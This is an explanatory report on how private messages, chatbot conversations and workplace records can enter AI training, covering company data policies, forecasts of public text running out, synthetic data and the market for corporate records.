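# Training AI on Private Communications and Workplace Data

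## What counts as private data, and how can it enter a model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on such models. During training, the program processes an enormous quantity of writing and adjusts itself to improve its predictions. Early models trained mostly on public text, which anyone can read without permission, such as open web pages, forums and encyclopaedias. Estimates differ on how long the supply of fresh public text will last, but developers have already begun turning to private text. They use, or want to use, conversations with chatbots, people's messages to each other, and workplace emails, chats and documents.

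OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of data for the company's models: the open internet, third-party partners, and the company's own users, human trainers and researchers. Private text can enter through the partners or the users. It can also come from the public web, as when somebody posts a stolen archive of emails and a crawler (software that copies web pages in bulk) collects it.

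### Private messages, user conversations, workplace records

Private data is text its authors did not publish, and three kinds matter to AI developers. Private messages are what people write to each other by email, text or messaging app, such as a text in which Alice tells a friend she is getting a divorce. User conversations are what people type or upload to an AI product, together with its replies and any ratings they give. For example, a man uploads a photo of his blood-test results, asks a chatbot whether to worry, and clicks the thumbs-down under its answer. Workplace records are an organisation's internal emails, chats, documents, support tickets, code and logs, such as the ticket in which an engineer works out why a customer's card payments kept failing.

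People tell chatbots things they would not put in a form. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone's HIV status, which is already sensitive, but a conversation in which the person asks for help may also disclose that the infection came from injecting drugs. The kinds of private data also overlap. When an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot, a workplace record becomes part of a user conversation, and the chatbot company's terms then matter as well as the employer's.

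A text is private if only certain people may read it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, defines personal data in *What is personal information* as information that relates to an identified or identifiable individual. A blog post in which a named woman describes her depression is therefore both public and personal. A wholesaler's confidential price list is private but, if it contains only products and prices, not personal, because information about a company does not count as personal data. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in between, a company credit card number that more than a hundred employees know. The number belongs to no one person but is still secret from everyone outside the company.

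Work email tends to mix personal data with business information. According to the ICO's *What is personal data?* (2022), a name and a corporate email address are personal data, but the content of the email is only personal data if it reveals something about the individual or has an impact on them. Removing names may therefore protect an employee but not an employer whose confidential price is in the email. Text can also be public against the wishes of the person it describes. Brown and colleagues mention doxing, where someone publishes another person's details to expose them.

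### How the text gets in

Suppose Priya, who manages accounts at a packaging firm, sends her colleague Tom this email: "Hallam's order ships on the 14th at £3.10 a unit, not £3.40. Dana is off for surgery until the 20th, so bring questions to me." It contains a confidential price, a customer's name and a fact about a third person's health. The email could influence a model in several ways, which use quite different information from it.

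Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Software splits the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Given "Hallam's order ships on the", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 4.6 if *p* is 1% and about 0.7 if it is 50% (using natural logarithms). The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the penalty. It does this for every token in the email and for every document in the collection.

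Pretraining uses all of a document's wording. The training calculation does not distinguish useful patterns, such as how colleagues correct a price, from specific details, such as £3.10 or Dana's surgery. Most of what a model gains from any one document is a slight adjustment towards general patterns, but models sometimes store particular passages, which researchers call memorisation.

Post-training comes later and shapes how the model behaves. In its simplest form, the developer collects examples of good work and trains the model to reproduce them, using much the same penalty as before. Priya's email could become such an example if someone paired it with an instruction like "tell a colleague about the corrected price and say who is covering". The model would again learn from the email's wording, but this time as a good answer to a particular request. A small set of these examples can change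 a model's manner considerably.

Another form of post-training uses ratings. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers use people's preferences between answers to train a second model, the reward model, to imitate their judgement. The reward model then scores the main model's answers, and the main model is adjusted towards higher scores. A rating is useless without the text it rates, so the text tends to be collected too. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* is unusually explicit that users who send feedback also hand over up to the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and material from connected apps, even if they have turned off the setting that saves chats. If Tom had asked Gemini about Priya's email in the morning and clicked a thumbs-down on something else that afternoon, her email could be included.

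The newest route is the training environment, a simulated workplace or task in which a model acts and receives a score. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, explain that the environment determines what actions the model can take and what effects they have, while a task adds an instruction and a grader. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores them, and training reinforces whatever the successful attempts had in common. These environments increasingly cover office work, with tasks such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, often inside imitations of commercial software.

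Corbitt (2025), in *How to Train Your Agent*, shows how real mail goes into one. His team wanted an assistant that could answer questions about an inbox. They needed a large, messy one, and private inboxes are hard to collect, so they used about 500,000 emails from Enron, the American energy company whose collapse led investigators to release its staff's mail. (Anyone can now download the collection, which makes it public text, although its authors published none of it.) The steps were roughly these:

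1. Take 20 emails from an inbox and have a large language model write questions that a user might plausibly ask about them, along with the answers.
2. Filter out questions that no real person would ask, which left a few thousand.
3. Give the model in training a question and tools for searching the inbox and opening messages.
4. Have another model compare its answer with the reference answer, and score it.

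A correct answer scored highest, admitting failure scored lower, and a wrong answer scored far lower still. Finding the answer in fewer steps added a small bonus. *ToolBrain* (2025) sets up nearly the same exercise on the same emails, where an attempt that crashed on a syntax error scored 0.0.

If Priya's email had been in that inbox, the question might have been "What is Hallam paying per unit now?" and the reference answer "£3.10". The model would have searched through her sentences to find it. This kind of training normally reinforces the model's own output, such as its choice of search terms and its decision to stop looking, and the model is under no direct pressure to predict the email word by word. It therefore uses the text less directly than pretraining does. But the answer is itself a fact from the inbox, and a model rewarded often enough for "£3.10" could presumably learn the figure.

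A training environment can draw on private data without including the original messages. The simulated mailbox in *Agent-World* (2026) takes only statistics from a large file of Enron mail, and its 2,000 structured messages are synthetic. Barber and Denain note that labs also use successful attempts in these environments as examples for the model to copy, and that some companies with their own products can build tasks out of user data.

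### Training, and what people mistake for training

In November 2025 a post spread on social media claiming that Gmail had enrolled its users in AI training on their private messages. Google denied it, and BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* called the reports misleading. The confusion is understandable, because a company can do at least five things with an email: train a model on it, let a model read it to answer one request, keep a copy, show it to a human reviewer, or use it to choose advertisements. Any of these can happen without the others.

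Reading is what people most often mistake for training. When Tom asks an assistant to summarise Priya's email, the software places her text in the model's input next to his request, and the model produces a summary. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the next person to use the model gets none of Priya's text from it. Google says in *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) that its Gmail assistant processes the email for the task and does not retain it, and that the company does not train its foundation models on personal emails.

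What happens to the other four depends on the product Tom uses. His employer may pay for an assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot Chat for work. Microsoft states that it does not use prompts, or work content in them, to train foundation models. Copilot Chat does log prompts and replies, and the employer's IT administrator can search the logs. So the company keeps a copy that someone may review, but the reviewer works at Tom's own company. Google's equivalent for organisations lets the administrator choose whether conversations are deleted after a set period, such as three months or three years, or kept indefinitely.

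Now say Tom is in a hurry and pastes the email into Gemini on his personal account, with the "Keep activity" setting on. Google's notice gives a different answer at nearly every point:

| Use | What happens to Priya's email |
|---|---|
| Reading | Gemini processes it to answer Tom |
| Retention | It stays in Tom's activity for 18 months, unless he changes the period or deletes it |
| Human review | Reviewers see a subset of chats, detached from the account; Google keeps those for up to three years, even if Tom deletes his copy |
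| Training | Google may use it to train generative AI models |
| Advertising | Google does not currently use Gemini chats to show Tom advertisements |

With the setting off, Google keeps the chat for 72 hours and does not train on it unless Tom sends feedback, though human reviewers may still see it for safety purposes. Using the email for advertising would be different, because Google could infer that Tom buys freight, for example, and show him ads for courier firms without changing any model.

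The categories overlap at the edges. Google lets people connect a personal Gmail account to its Search services so that answers can draw on their mail. Google says it does not train directly on the inbox. It does train on the summaries and excerpts the system makes to answer questions, after steps to reduce the personal information in them, and it adds that where an email is brief "the summary may just be the email". Priya's email is two sentences long, so if Tom had forwarded it to a connected account and asked about the Hallam order, there could be very little difference between the system reading it and training on it.

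Retention matters because a company can only train later on data it has kept. But King and colleagues observe that even after deleting data, a developer may continue to benefit from it through models already trained on it.

### Who can say yes?

Under an opt-out arrangement, a company trains on a person's data unless they refuse; under an opt-in arrangement, it does so only if they agree. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes both. The company may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns this off, but it does not train on business customers' data unless the organisation chooses to share it. Everyday usage reverses the terms. OpenAI says business customers are "opted out" by default, which is an opt-in arrangement, and the viral claim that Gmail users had been "automatically opted in" described an opt-out one. A refusal also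 tends to apply only to future data; at OpenAI, it covers new conversations.

Either way, the account holder makes the choice, but an email concerns other people too. Priya wrote this one and Tom received it. Dana appears in it and has probably never seen it. Hallam has an interest in keeping its price quiet, the firm employs Priya and Tom and will regard the message as its own, and a platform such as Microsoft or Google carries and stores it. When Tom pastes the email into his personal Gemini account, his setting applies. Google's notice says that to summarise an email from a named contact, the company processes personal data about other people that the user has supplied. On a work account, the employer decides. OpenAI lets organisations share feedback, test data and the inputs and outputs of its programming interface for training, and they control this for a project or for the whole organisation,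 whether or not Priya knows the setting exists.

Brown and colleagues show that letting people withdraw their own words would do little to protect their privacy. In one example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce. If everything Alice wrote is deleted, Bob's reply asking about custody of the children still reveals it. If their whole conversation is deleted, the news remains in a message from Bob to Charlie. Brown and colleagues found a real instance in the Enron emails, where an employee had sent a colleague the social security number of his wife, who did not work at Enron, to arrange insurance. They conclude that no individual can give informed consent on behalf of everyone their text involves.

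People forward emails every day without asking everyone mentioned in them, and nobody thinks the warehouse needs Dana's consent to learn when she is back. To distinguish acceptable sharing from a breach of privacy, Brown and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting it came from. Five things define the flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. Changing any one of them may change what people expect. Dana would expect the information to reach the warehouse, but not a model that answers strangers, possibly including Hallam's competitors.

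That seems right about pretraining, where the whole text goes in. It applies much less to a mailbox of synthetic messages that uses only statistics from real ones, since the messages contain hardly anything about a particular writer. Brown and colleagues, writing in 2022, were not considering such environments, and their own rule is stricter: developers should train only on text that its writers explicitly meant for the public. That rule would keep Priya's email out of pretraining whatever Tom's settings were. It would also exclude a fair amount of the open web, because many people who post publicly are writing for their friends.

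## Is public text really running out?

A rule that closed off much of the open web would shrink a supply that some forecasters already expect to run short. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the best-known forecast, compared the amount of public text with the growth of training datasets and estimated that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2024. A revision under the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the most likely date to 2028. The forecast describes the point at which one training run would use about as much public text as exists in usable form, so that the next dataset could not be much bigger. Other developers could still train on the same text.

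### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues use Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines can reach. In Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training datasets build on, the average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about four bytes per token, 250 billion such pages would hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers gave each input a range and simulated the combinations, which produced a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the page count, which could be between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion.

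A lot of this text is spam, boilerplate or gibberish. In experiments, models did better after developers discarded much of the web, so Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10% and 40% of the text left after removing duplicates is good enough to use without much loss. They then raised their estimate because developers can train on the same text several times, though each pass, called an epoch, adds less than the one before. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. The researchers lowered the top of that range to 5 because reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes.

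Suppose a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is good enough to train on and repetition triples its value. The effective stock is then about 306 trillion tokens, of which about 100 trillion are distinct. The published figure, which again combines ranges, is around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The 2022 version estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, because it assumed that good data had to be about half books, scientific papers and similar curated material. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections. According to Villalobos and colleagues, that finding raised the estimate fivefold, and training on the same text more than once raised it by another two to five times. Two findings in two years moved the forecast by four years, which is a reason to treat the current date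 as tentative.

### How many years is that?

If a dataset of *D* tokens grows by a factor of *g* every year, it reaches *D* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. Setting that equal to the stock *S* and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = ln(*S* / *D*) / ln(*g*)

Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 that training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% range of about 1.9 to 3.0. If that growth continued, datasets would reach the size of a 300-trillion-token stock in ln(20) / ln(2.4), or about 3.4 years, in late 2027. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of both ranges and for slower growth of 1.5-fold a year.

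| Yearly growth in dataset size | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0-fold | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 2.4-fold | 2.2 years | 3.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.9-fold | 3.0 years | 4.7 years | 6.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 4.7 years | 7.4 years | 10.4 years |

The stock matters less than one might expect. At 2.4-fold growth, ten times as much text buys only 2.6 more years. The growth rate matters a great deal, and it depends on developers' choices and budgets, which can change faster than the web does. (The sum also treats the stock as fixed. If it grew by 5% a year, that would add a little over two months to the 3.4 years.)

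Besides extending the historical trend, the researchers projected how much text developers would want given the computing power they could afford. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, where a parameter is one of the model's weights. Experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, often called the Chinchilla results after the model they trained, suggested that a fixed amount of computation produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. So if a run uses *C* operations on *M* parameters and *D* tokens, then *C* = 6*MD* and *M* = *D*/20, which gives *D* = √(20*C*/6). A run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which the researchers expected in about 2028, would use roughly 400 trillion tokens.

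Averaging the two projections gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for full use of the stock. Full use would come earlier if developers overtrain, which means training smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests so that the finished models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by a factor of 5 would bring full use forward to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025. They made these forecasts in June 2024 from the trends of that time, but a 2026 filtering experiment, described below, still uses their estimate of how much text is on the internet.

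Villalobos and colleagues didn't expect much from private text. They estimated that closed social media platforms hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion) and that messaging apps hold a similar amount. Adding both to a high estimate for the indexed web gives about 3 quadrillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use most of the private text, because training on it would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected that use and would probably provoke lawsuits. They also noted that social media posts are worse training material than web pages and that the data is split among rival companies.

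Those objections apply best to a single developer trying to collect everybody's messages. A company that owns both a platform and a model can use its own share without negotiating with anyone. The sum also leaves out company email and documents. The researchers also suggested that models might learn from the messages users send them, and that some such learning from the world would probably become necessary for AI to surpass human knowledge of it. OpenAI and Google already reserve the right to train on conversations from personal accounts, under the settings described earlier.

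### Text that exists but is off limits

Website owners can shrink the supply of public text for AI training without deleting anything. They usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers they want to keep away from some or all of their site. Crawler operators can ignore the file. Owners can also forbid crawling or AI training in their terms of service.

For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, traced changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains that feed three widely used training collections. In C4, one of those collections, robots.txt restrictions came to cover more than 5% of all tokens in a single year, between 2023 and 2024, and more than 28% of tokens from the most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted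 crawling for 45% of C4. Many sites' terms forbade crawling that their robots.txt files allowed, so a crawler that obeys only robots.txt can collect a good deal of text against the owners' terms.

In the formula above, losing 5% of the stock brings forward the date when it runs out by about three weeks, losing 28% by about four and a half months, and losing 45% by only eight months. Access restrictions therefore have little effect on that date, but they fall most heavily on frequently updated sites, such as news outlets and forums, which models need to learn about recent events. They also favour developers who collected early, because a site's refusal in 2024 doesn't erase a copy made in 2021.

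Some site owners block crawlers so they can charge for access. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the forum site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and began testing a way for sites to charge crawlers per visit. Anyone can still read most of these pages in a browser, but an AI developer may need a contract to collect them, and small developers may be unable to afford one.

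### Getting more out of the same text

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens excludes at least 60% of the web as too low in quality to use. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, questioned whether developers need to discard this text. They took a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, and made five filtered versions that kept from 50% of the text down to 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version until further training stopped helping, and measured how well the models predicted text they had not seen.

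Small models did better on filtered text however long they trained. But from about 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually beat all the others. The researchers also added documents with their words in random order. These ended up improving the larger models, presumably because related words, such as "Paris" and "France", still appeared together.

If that held at full scale, there would be far more usable text than Epoch assumed. Mohri and colleagues estimated that, for a copy of Common Crawl containing 240 trillion tokens, training on all of it might become the best choice at about 10^30 operations, twenty times the size of the run that Epoch expected around 2028. Below that scale, filtering gives better results, but strict filtering leaves little text. One widely used filter cuts those 240 trillion tokens to about 3.8 trillion, less than a fifth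 of what a model with a trillion parameters would need under the Chinchilla ratio. The shortage of good text is therefore real at today's scale, but it depends on how much computing is available for training.

Methods for training on the same text many times have also improved since 2024. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that older recipes performed worse than they needed to. It adjusts the training settings to suit repetition and combines the predictions of several models. On a dataset of only 100 million tokens, this lowered the prediction penalty by more than 0.15, which means the model gives the correct next token about 16% more probability on average. Nobody has published a comparable result for trillions of tokens. Scarcity also varies by language, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026)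 cites evidence that good text in one language can partly make up for missing text in another.

Developers can also write new text with the models they already have. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, which Villalobos and colleagues compared with the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. (Paying people would be slower. By their arithmetic, ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars.)

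The worry about this synthetic data is model collapse. When each model trains only on the output of the one before, the text becomes more uniform and less like what people write, and rare things disappear first. Suppose an unusual phrase appears in one document in 10,000, and a developer generates 10,000 documents to train the next model. There is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case the next model can't learn it. Over several generations, the rare cases disappear.

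The argument is strongest when synthetic text replaces human text. In the example, a developer who added the generated documents to the originals would keep the phrase, and Villalobos and colleagues list several studies in which mixing the two reduced the damage. Synthetic data also works much better where software can check it. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems, trained entirely on synthetic examples. Software can verify a proof or run code, but it cannot reliably check whether a generated account of a bereavement is realistic, or whether a generated email gives a price that any customer pays.

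Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that the leading laboratories were widely using synthetic data by September 2026. They had not tested whether it can enlarge a dataset without making the model worse, and they treat that as an open question.

Images and video help less. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Even if those tokens were worth as much as text, adding them would multiply the raw stock by about four, making it last a little over a year and a half longer at 2.4-fold annual growth.

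### Do developers still need as much?

In 2024 the case for worrying about text rested on the belief that scaling models up had probably been the most important way of making them more capable, as Besiroglu, one of the Epoch researchers, told Fortune (2024). That belief has weakened. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

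That is less than one five-hundredth of the computing at which Epoch expected text to run out. With 10^26 in the formula from earlier, the Chinchilla ratio calls for at most about 18 trillion tokens, hardly more than Llama 3 used. Overtrained models use more, and Patel and Han say that frontier models can have up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the ratio recommends. For a fixed amount of computing, data needs grow with the square root of that factor, so a model overtrained a hundredfold would use about 180 trillion tokens. Epoch's 2.4-fold trend, continued from Llama 3, reaches about 150 trillion by the end of 2026. The disclosure is therefore compatible with datasets that have barely grown since 2024 and with ones that have grown as forecast. Only the developers know which is the case, and they rarely publish the size of their datasets.

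"Algorithmic progress" can also include better use of text. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful data selection probably matters less for large models, and their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than Kaplan's figure. Still, Kaplan's use of the term "algorithmic" does not imply that data no longer matters.

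Post-training provides the clearest sign that developers can make progress without more text. Pretraining loss is the average of the prediction penalty described in the previous section, measured on text the model has not seen. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their losses are almost identical, between 0.902 and 0.904, but their scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index rise from 127 to 142.5 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, and their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the tests did not all use the same settings, but this is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.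 Epoch AI found that the best score on its own version of the index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The growth sped up around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

Pretraining hasn't stalled either. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Using those figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If a shortage of text were already holding developers back, it ought to have slowed this decline. But the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the acceleration may apply more to code than to prose, and it is unclear from the figures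 how much of it came from new data. Workplace records can also be useful without being trained on. A company's unpublished code makes a good test because it is unlikely to have leaked into the training data.

The claim that public text is running out is weakest as a claim about quantity. No published evidence shows that a model has used up the stock, and the projected date for running out depends on a growth rate that developers may already have abandoned. The claim is stronger for high-quality text, at least until computing budgets grow several thousandfold, and strongest for access, because site owners have been restricting their pages since 2023. A shortage of public text would explain some of the interest in private data, but that interest would probably continue even if the web were unlimited, since the web doesn't contain the emails in which people like Priya get their work done.

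## Why do developers want private data in particular?

Workplace emails are valuable to AI developers because they show how people do their jobs, while the web mostly holds the finished work. A published annual report, for example, leaves out the three weeks of messages in which the finance team worked out why two spreadsheets didn't match. This missing record mattered less when developers were building chatbots to answer questions. They are now building agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as processing an invoice, and an agent has to get each step right.

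### Examples of work in progress

ifeng's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese report on the demand for office chat logs, gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. The employee files a ticket, engineers discuss the cause on Slack (a workplace messaging app), someone emails the solution, and the code-hosting site GitHub records the change that fixed it. Together these give a developer a problem, the reasoning and a result that worked. The developer could set a model the same ticket in a training environment and score whether its change fixes the login. Open-source programmers already argue about bugs in public, so the web has some material like this for software. Hardly anyone publishes the equivalent for payroll or freight.

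Real records are also messy, with duplicate invoices, out-of-date price lists and replies sent to the wrong thread. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells simulated workplaces to AI laboratories, told Forbes that developers need this noise to test models accurately, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

Developers are spending as if they believe this. The Information interviewed about 20 founders, brokers and advisers and found that demand for internal chats, emails, meeting recordings and code histories had surged as agents took on jobs like customer service and invoice checking, according to Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026). Protege, a data broker, said its transactions had risen from $30 million in 2025 to at least $100 million in 2026. But spending is weak evidence that the data works. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup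 Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) notes that no company has released tests comparing real workplace data with the alternatives. Buyers also seem to care about more than volume. Nick Heiner, who builds training environments at the data company Surge AI, said that one company's Slack messages alone, if varied and detailed enough, can be more valuable than another company's chats, emails and calendars combined.

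### What users reveal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula, reports an error, and types "thanks, that works" after the third attempt. The user never rated an answer, but the developer now has two wrong answers, a right one, and a request its own staff might never have thought to test. Programming assistants give a clearer signal because the software can record whether the programmer kept a suggestion. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, collects the suggestions that users of its Copilot assistant accept or modify, along with what they typed and the surrounding code.

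GitHub has reported some evidence that private data helps. It built its first models from public data and hand-crafted code samples, then added data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, and reported "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". It did not say how large the increases were, and programmers sometimes accept code that later turns out to be wrong. Because the added data came from employees, the result is weaker evidence for collecting customers' data. GitHub argues that data from a wider range of users would improve the models for a wider range of tasks, which seems plausible.

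Anthropic makes a broader case in *Updates to our consumer terms*. It argues that real conversations show which answers people find useful and also improve safety, partly by improving the classifiers that detect misuse. A classifier has to distinguish someone planning to poison a relative from a nurse asking about an overdose, and invented examples tend to make the difference too obvious. Real conversations include borderline cases and the disguises people use to get around refusals. Anthropic explains how the data helps but gives no measurements.

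The safety argument is a good one for classifiers, but it does not justify everything the policy allows, because a developer could train its classifiers on conversations and keep those conversations out of its main models. The argument is also weaker if people can refuse, since those misusing the product have the strongest reason to do so, and the remaining conversations would presumably be the least useful for catching them.

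### Data that rivals cannot copy

Any developer can download Common Crawl, so public text gives nobody a lasting lead. Conversations stay with the company that runs the product, and competitors cannot buy them the way they can buy more computing power. GitHub may share Copilot data with Microsoft but does not give it to independent model providers, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub jumps on the bandwagon and will use your data*.

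Bought data is often less exclusive. In June 2026 Google offered to pay some Android developers for their apps' code. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) quotes Google's assurance that the deal was "non-exclusive", so the developers could sell the same code to others.

Exclusive data can also help a developer get more of it. More users produce more conversations, which the developer uses to improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. Suppose a model mishandles a certain tax form in one conversation in 100,000. A company with 50,000 conversations a day would see the mistake about once every two days, while a company with 50 million would see it 500 times a day. Both will quickly find the common mistakes, so the bigger company's advantage is in the rare ones, and even there the 500th example adds little to the first 50. GitHub's results support only one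 step in this cycle, that data improves the product. People also choose an assistant for its price, or because their employer has already bought it.

### Why business accounts are usually exempt

Companies that want conversations for training mostly do not train on those of business customers. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts unless users opted out. The change did not affect its Business and Enterprise plans. Pro and Pro+ are paid plans, so paying for Copilot does not by itself exempt a user. OpenAI and Anthropic make a similar distinction between business and other customers.

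Bargaining power explains it better. Businesses worry that their data will end up "sharpening your competitors' tools", as the standfirst of *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business* (Frawley, 2026) puts it. Priya's employer would not want a model to learn what Hallam pays and then help a rival firm prepare a bid. Some customers write that concern into their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only through university-managed Business or Enterprise licences. Staff may use a personal plan only if they have turned off AI training and obtained written approval in advance.

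Developers also have a financial reason not to train on business customers' data without permission. A firm that pays $30 a month for each of 5,000 employees brings in $1.8 million a year. Brokers trying to buy companies' internal files in 2026 mentioned one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The brokers would presumably charge AI laboratories more than that, but a developer that trained on the firm's data without permission would still risk losing yearly revenue to get something it could buy once. An individual paying $20 a month is less of a risk, since they have no lawyer and rarely leave over a data setting.

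Leaks of training data add to the risk. *Inside Big Tech’s underground race to buy AI training data*, a 2024 Reuters article carried by The Star, reported that AI systems had reproduced newspaper paragraphs and images of real people from their training data. In it, Daniela Braga of the data supplier Defined.ai said she avoided buying content from old online platforms because a model might generate something resembling a person who had never approved it. If a model leaked one customer's contract, its developer could lose many business customers at once, since each would worry that its own contracts might leak.

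Cleaning the data and checking that its use is legal also cost money. When Google bid for the internal records of the bankrupt American carrier Spirit Airlines, it had to choose and pay an independent firm to remove personal details, according to Huxiu's *Spirit Airlines破产后内部数据被Google千万美元收购用于AI训练* (2026). The flight attendants' union objected anyway, and Google agreed to a privacy covenant with the union before a judge approved the sale in November 2026. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill in Washington state that would prohibit such sales even after de-identification. A developer can spread the cost of one set of terms and one filtering system over millions of consumer accounts, whereas business customers would each want to negotiate.

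The division is not strict, however. Wall (2026) says in *The great personal data training pipeline* that nearly half of the people who use AI at work do so through personal accounts, on terms that allow training. Wall's company sells a competing assistant, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. But if it is even roughly right, developers are receiving a lot of business data through personal accounts, from people like Tom who paste in a client's email in a hurry.

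### Who may read Slack?

Companies that make workplace software hold their customers' records, and some now restrict which AI systems can access them. On 29 May 2025 Salesforce, which owns Slack, announced new terms for the interface other software uses to read Slack messages. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) states that the terms took effect immediately for new apps and on 30 June for existing ones. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) explains that they prohibited bulk exports, long-term copies and the use of the data in large language models. The Information reported that Slack had blocked other firms from searching or storing messages even with customers' permission.

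Glean, which sells a search tool covering all of a company's applications, had been copying Slack messages into a permanent index so customers could search them alongside their other files. It told customers that under the new terms it could query Slack only one request at a time, and that its results would depend on the quality of Slack's search.

Salesforce said it was protecting customers. Its spokesperson told Reuters that AI "raises critical considerations around how customer data is handled", according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). Morgan, in *Salesforce Rivals Blocked From Using Slack Data*, saw a competitive move to protect Agentforce, Salesforce's own agent product. Both explanations could be true. National Law Review also reported an industry suspicion that Salesforce wanted the conversations to develop its own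 AI. Slack's *Privacy Principles* say the company does not train generative models on customer data, though its supplemental terms let Salesforce train some models on it under a heading about search optimisation. Salesforce could benefit without any training, because an assistant that can search a firm's whole message history will usually give better answers than one that can't.

By October 2025 Slack was again offering outside apps limited access to messages. With a user's permission, an app can search messages to answer that user's request, but the rules in Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* prohibit storing or copying the results or training AI models on them. Slack (2025) also clarified that its limits on distributed apps had never covered tools that companies build for their own use.

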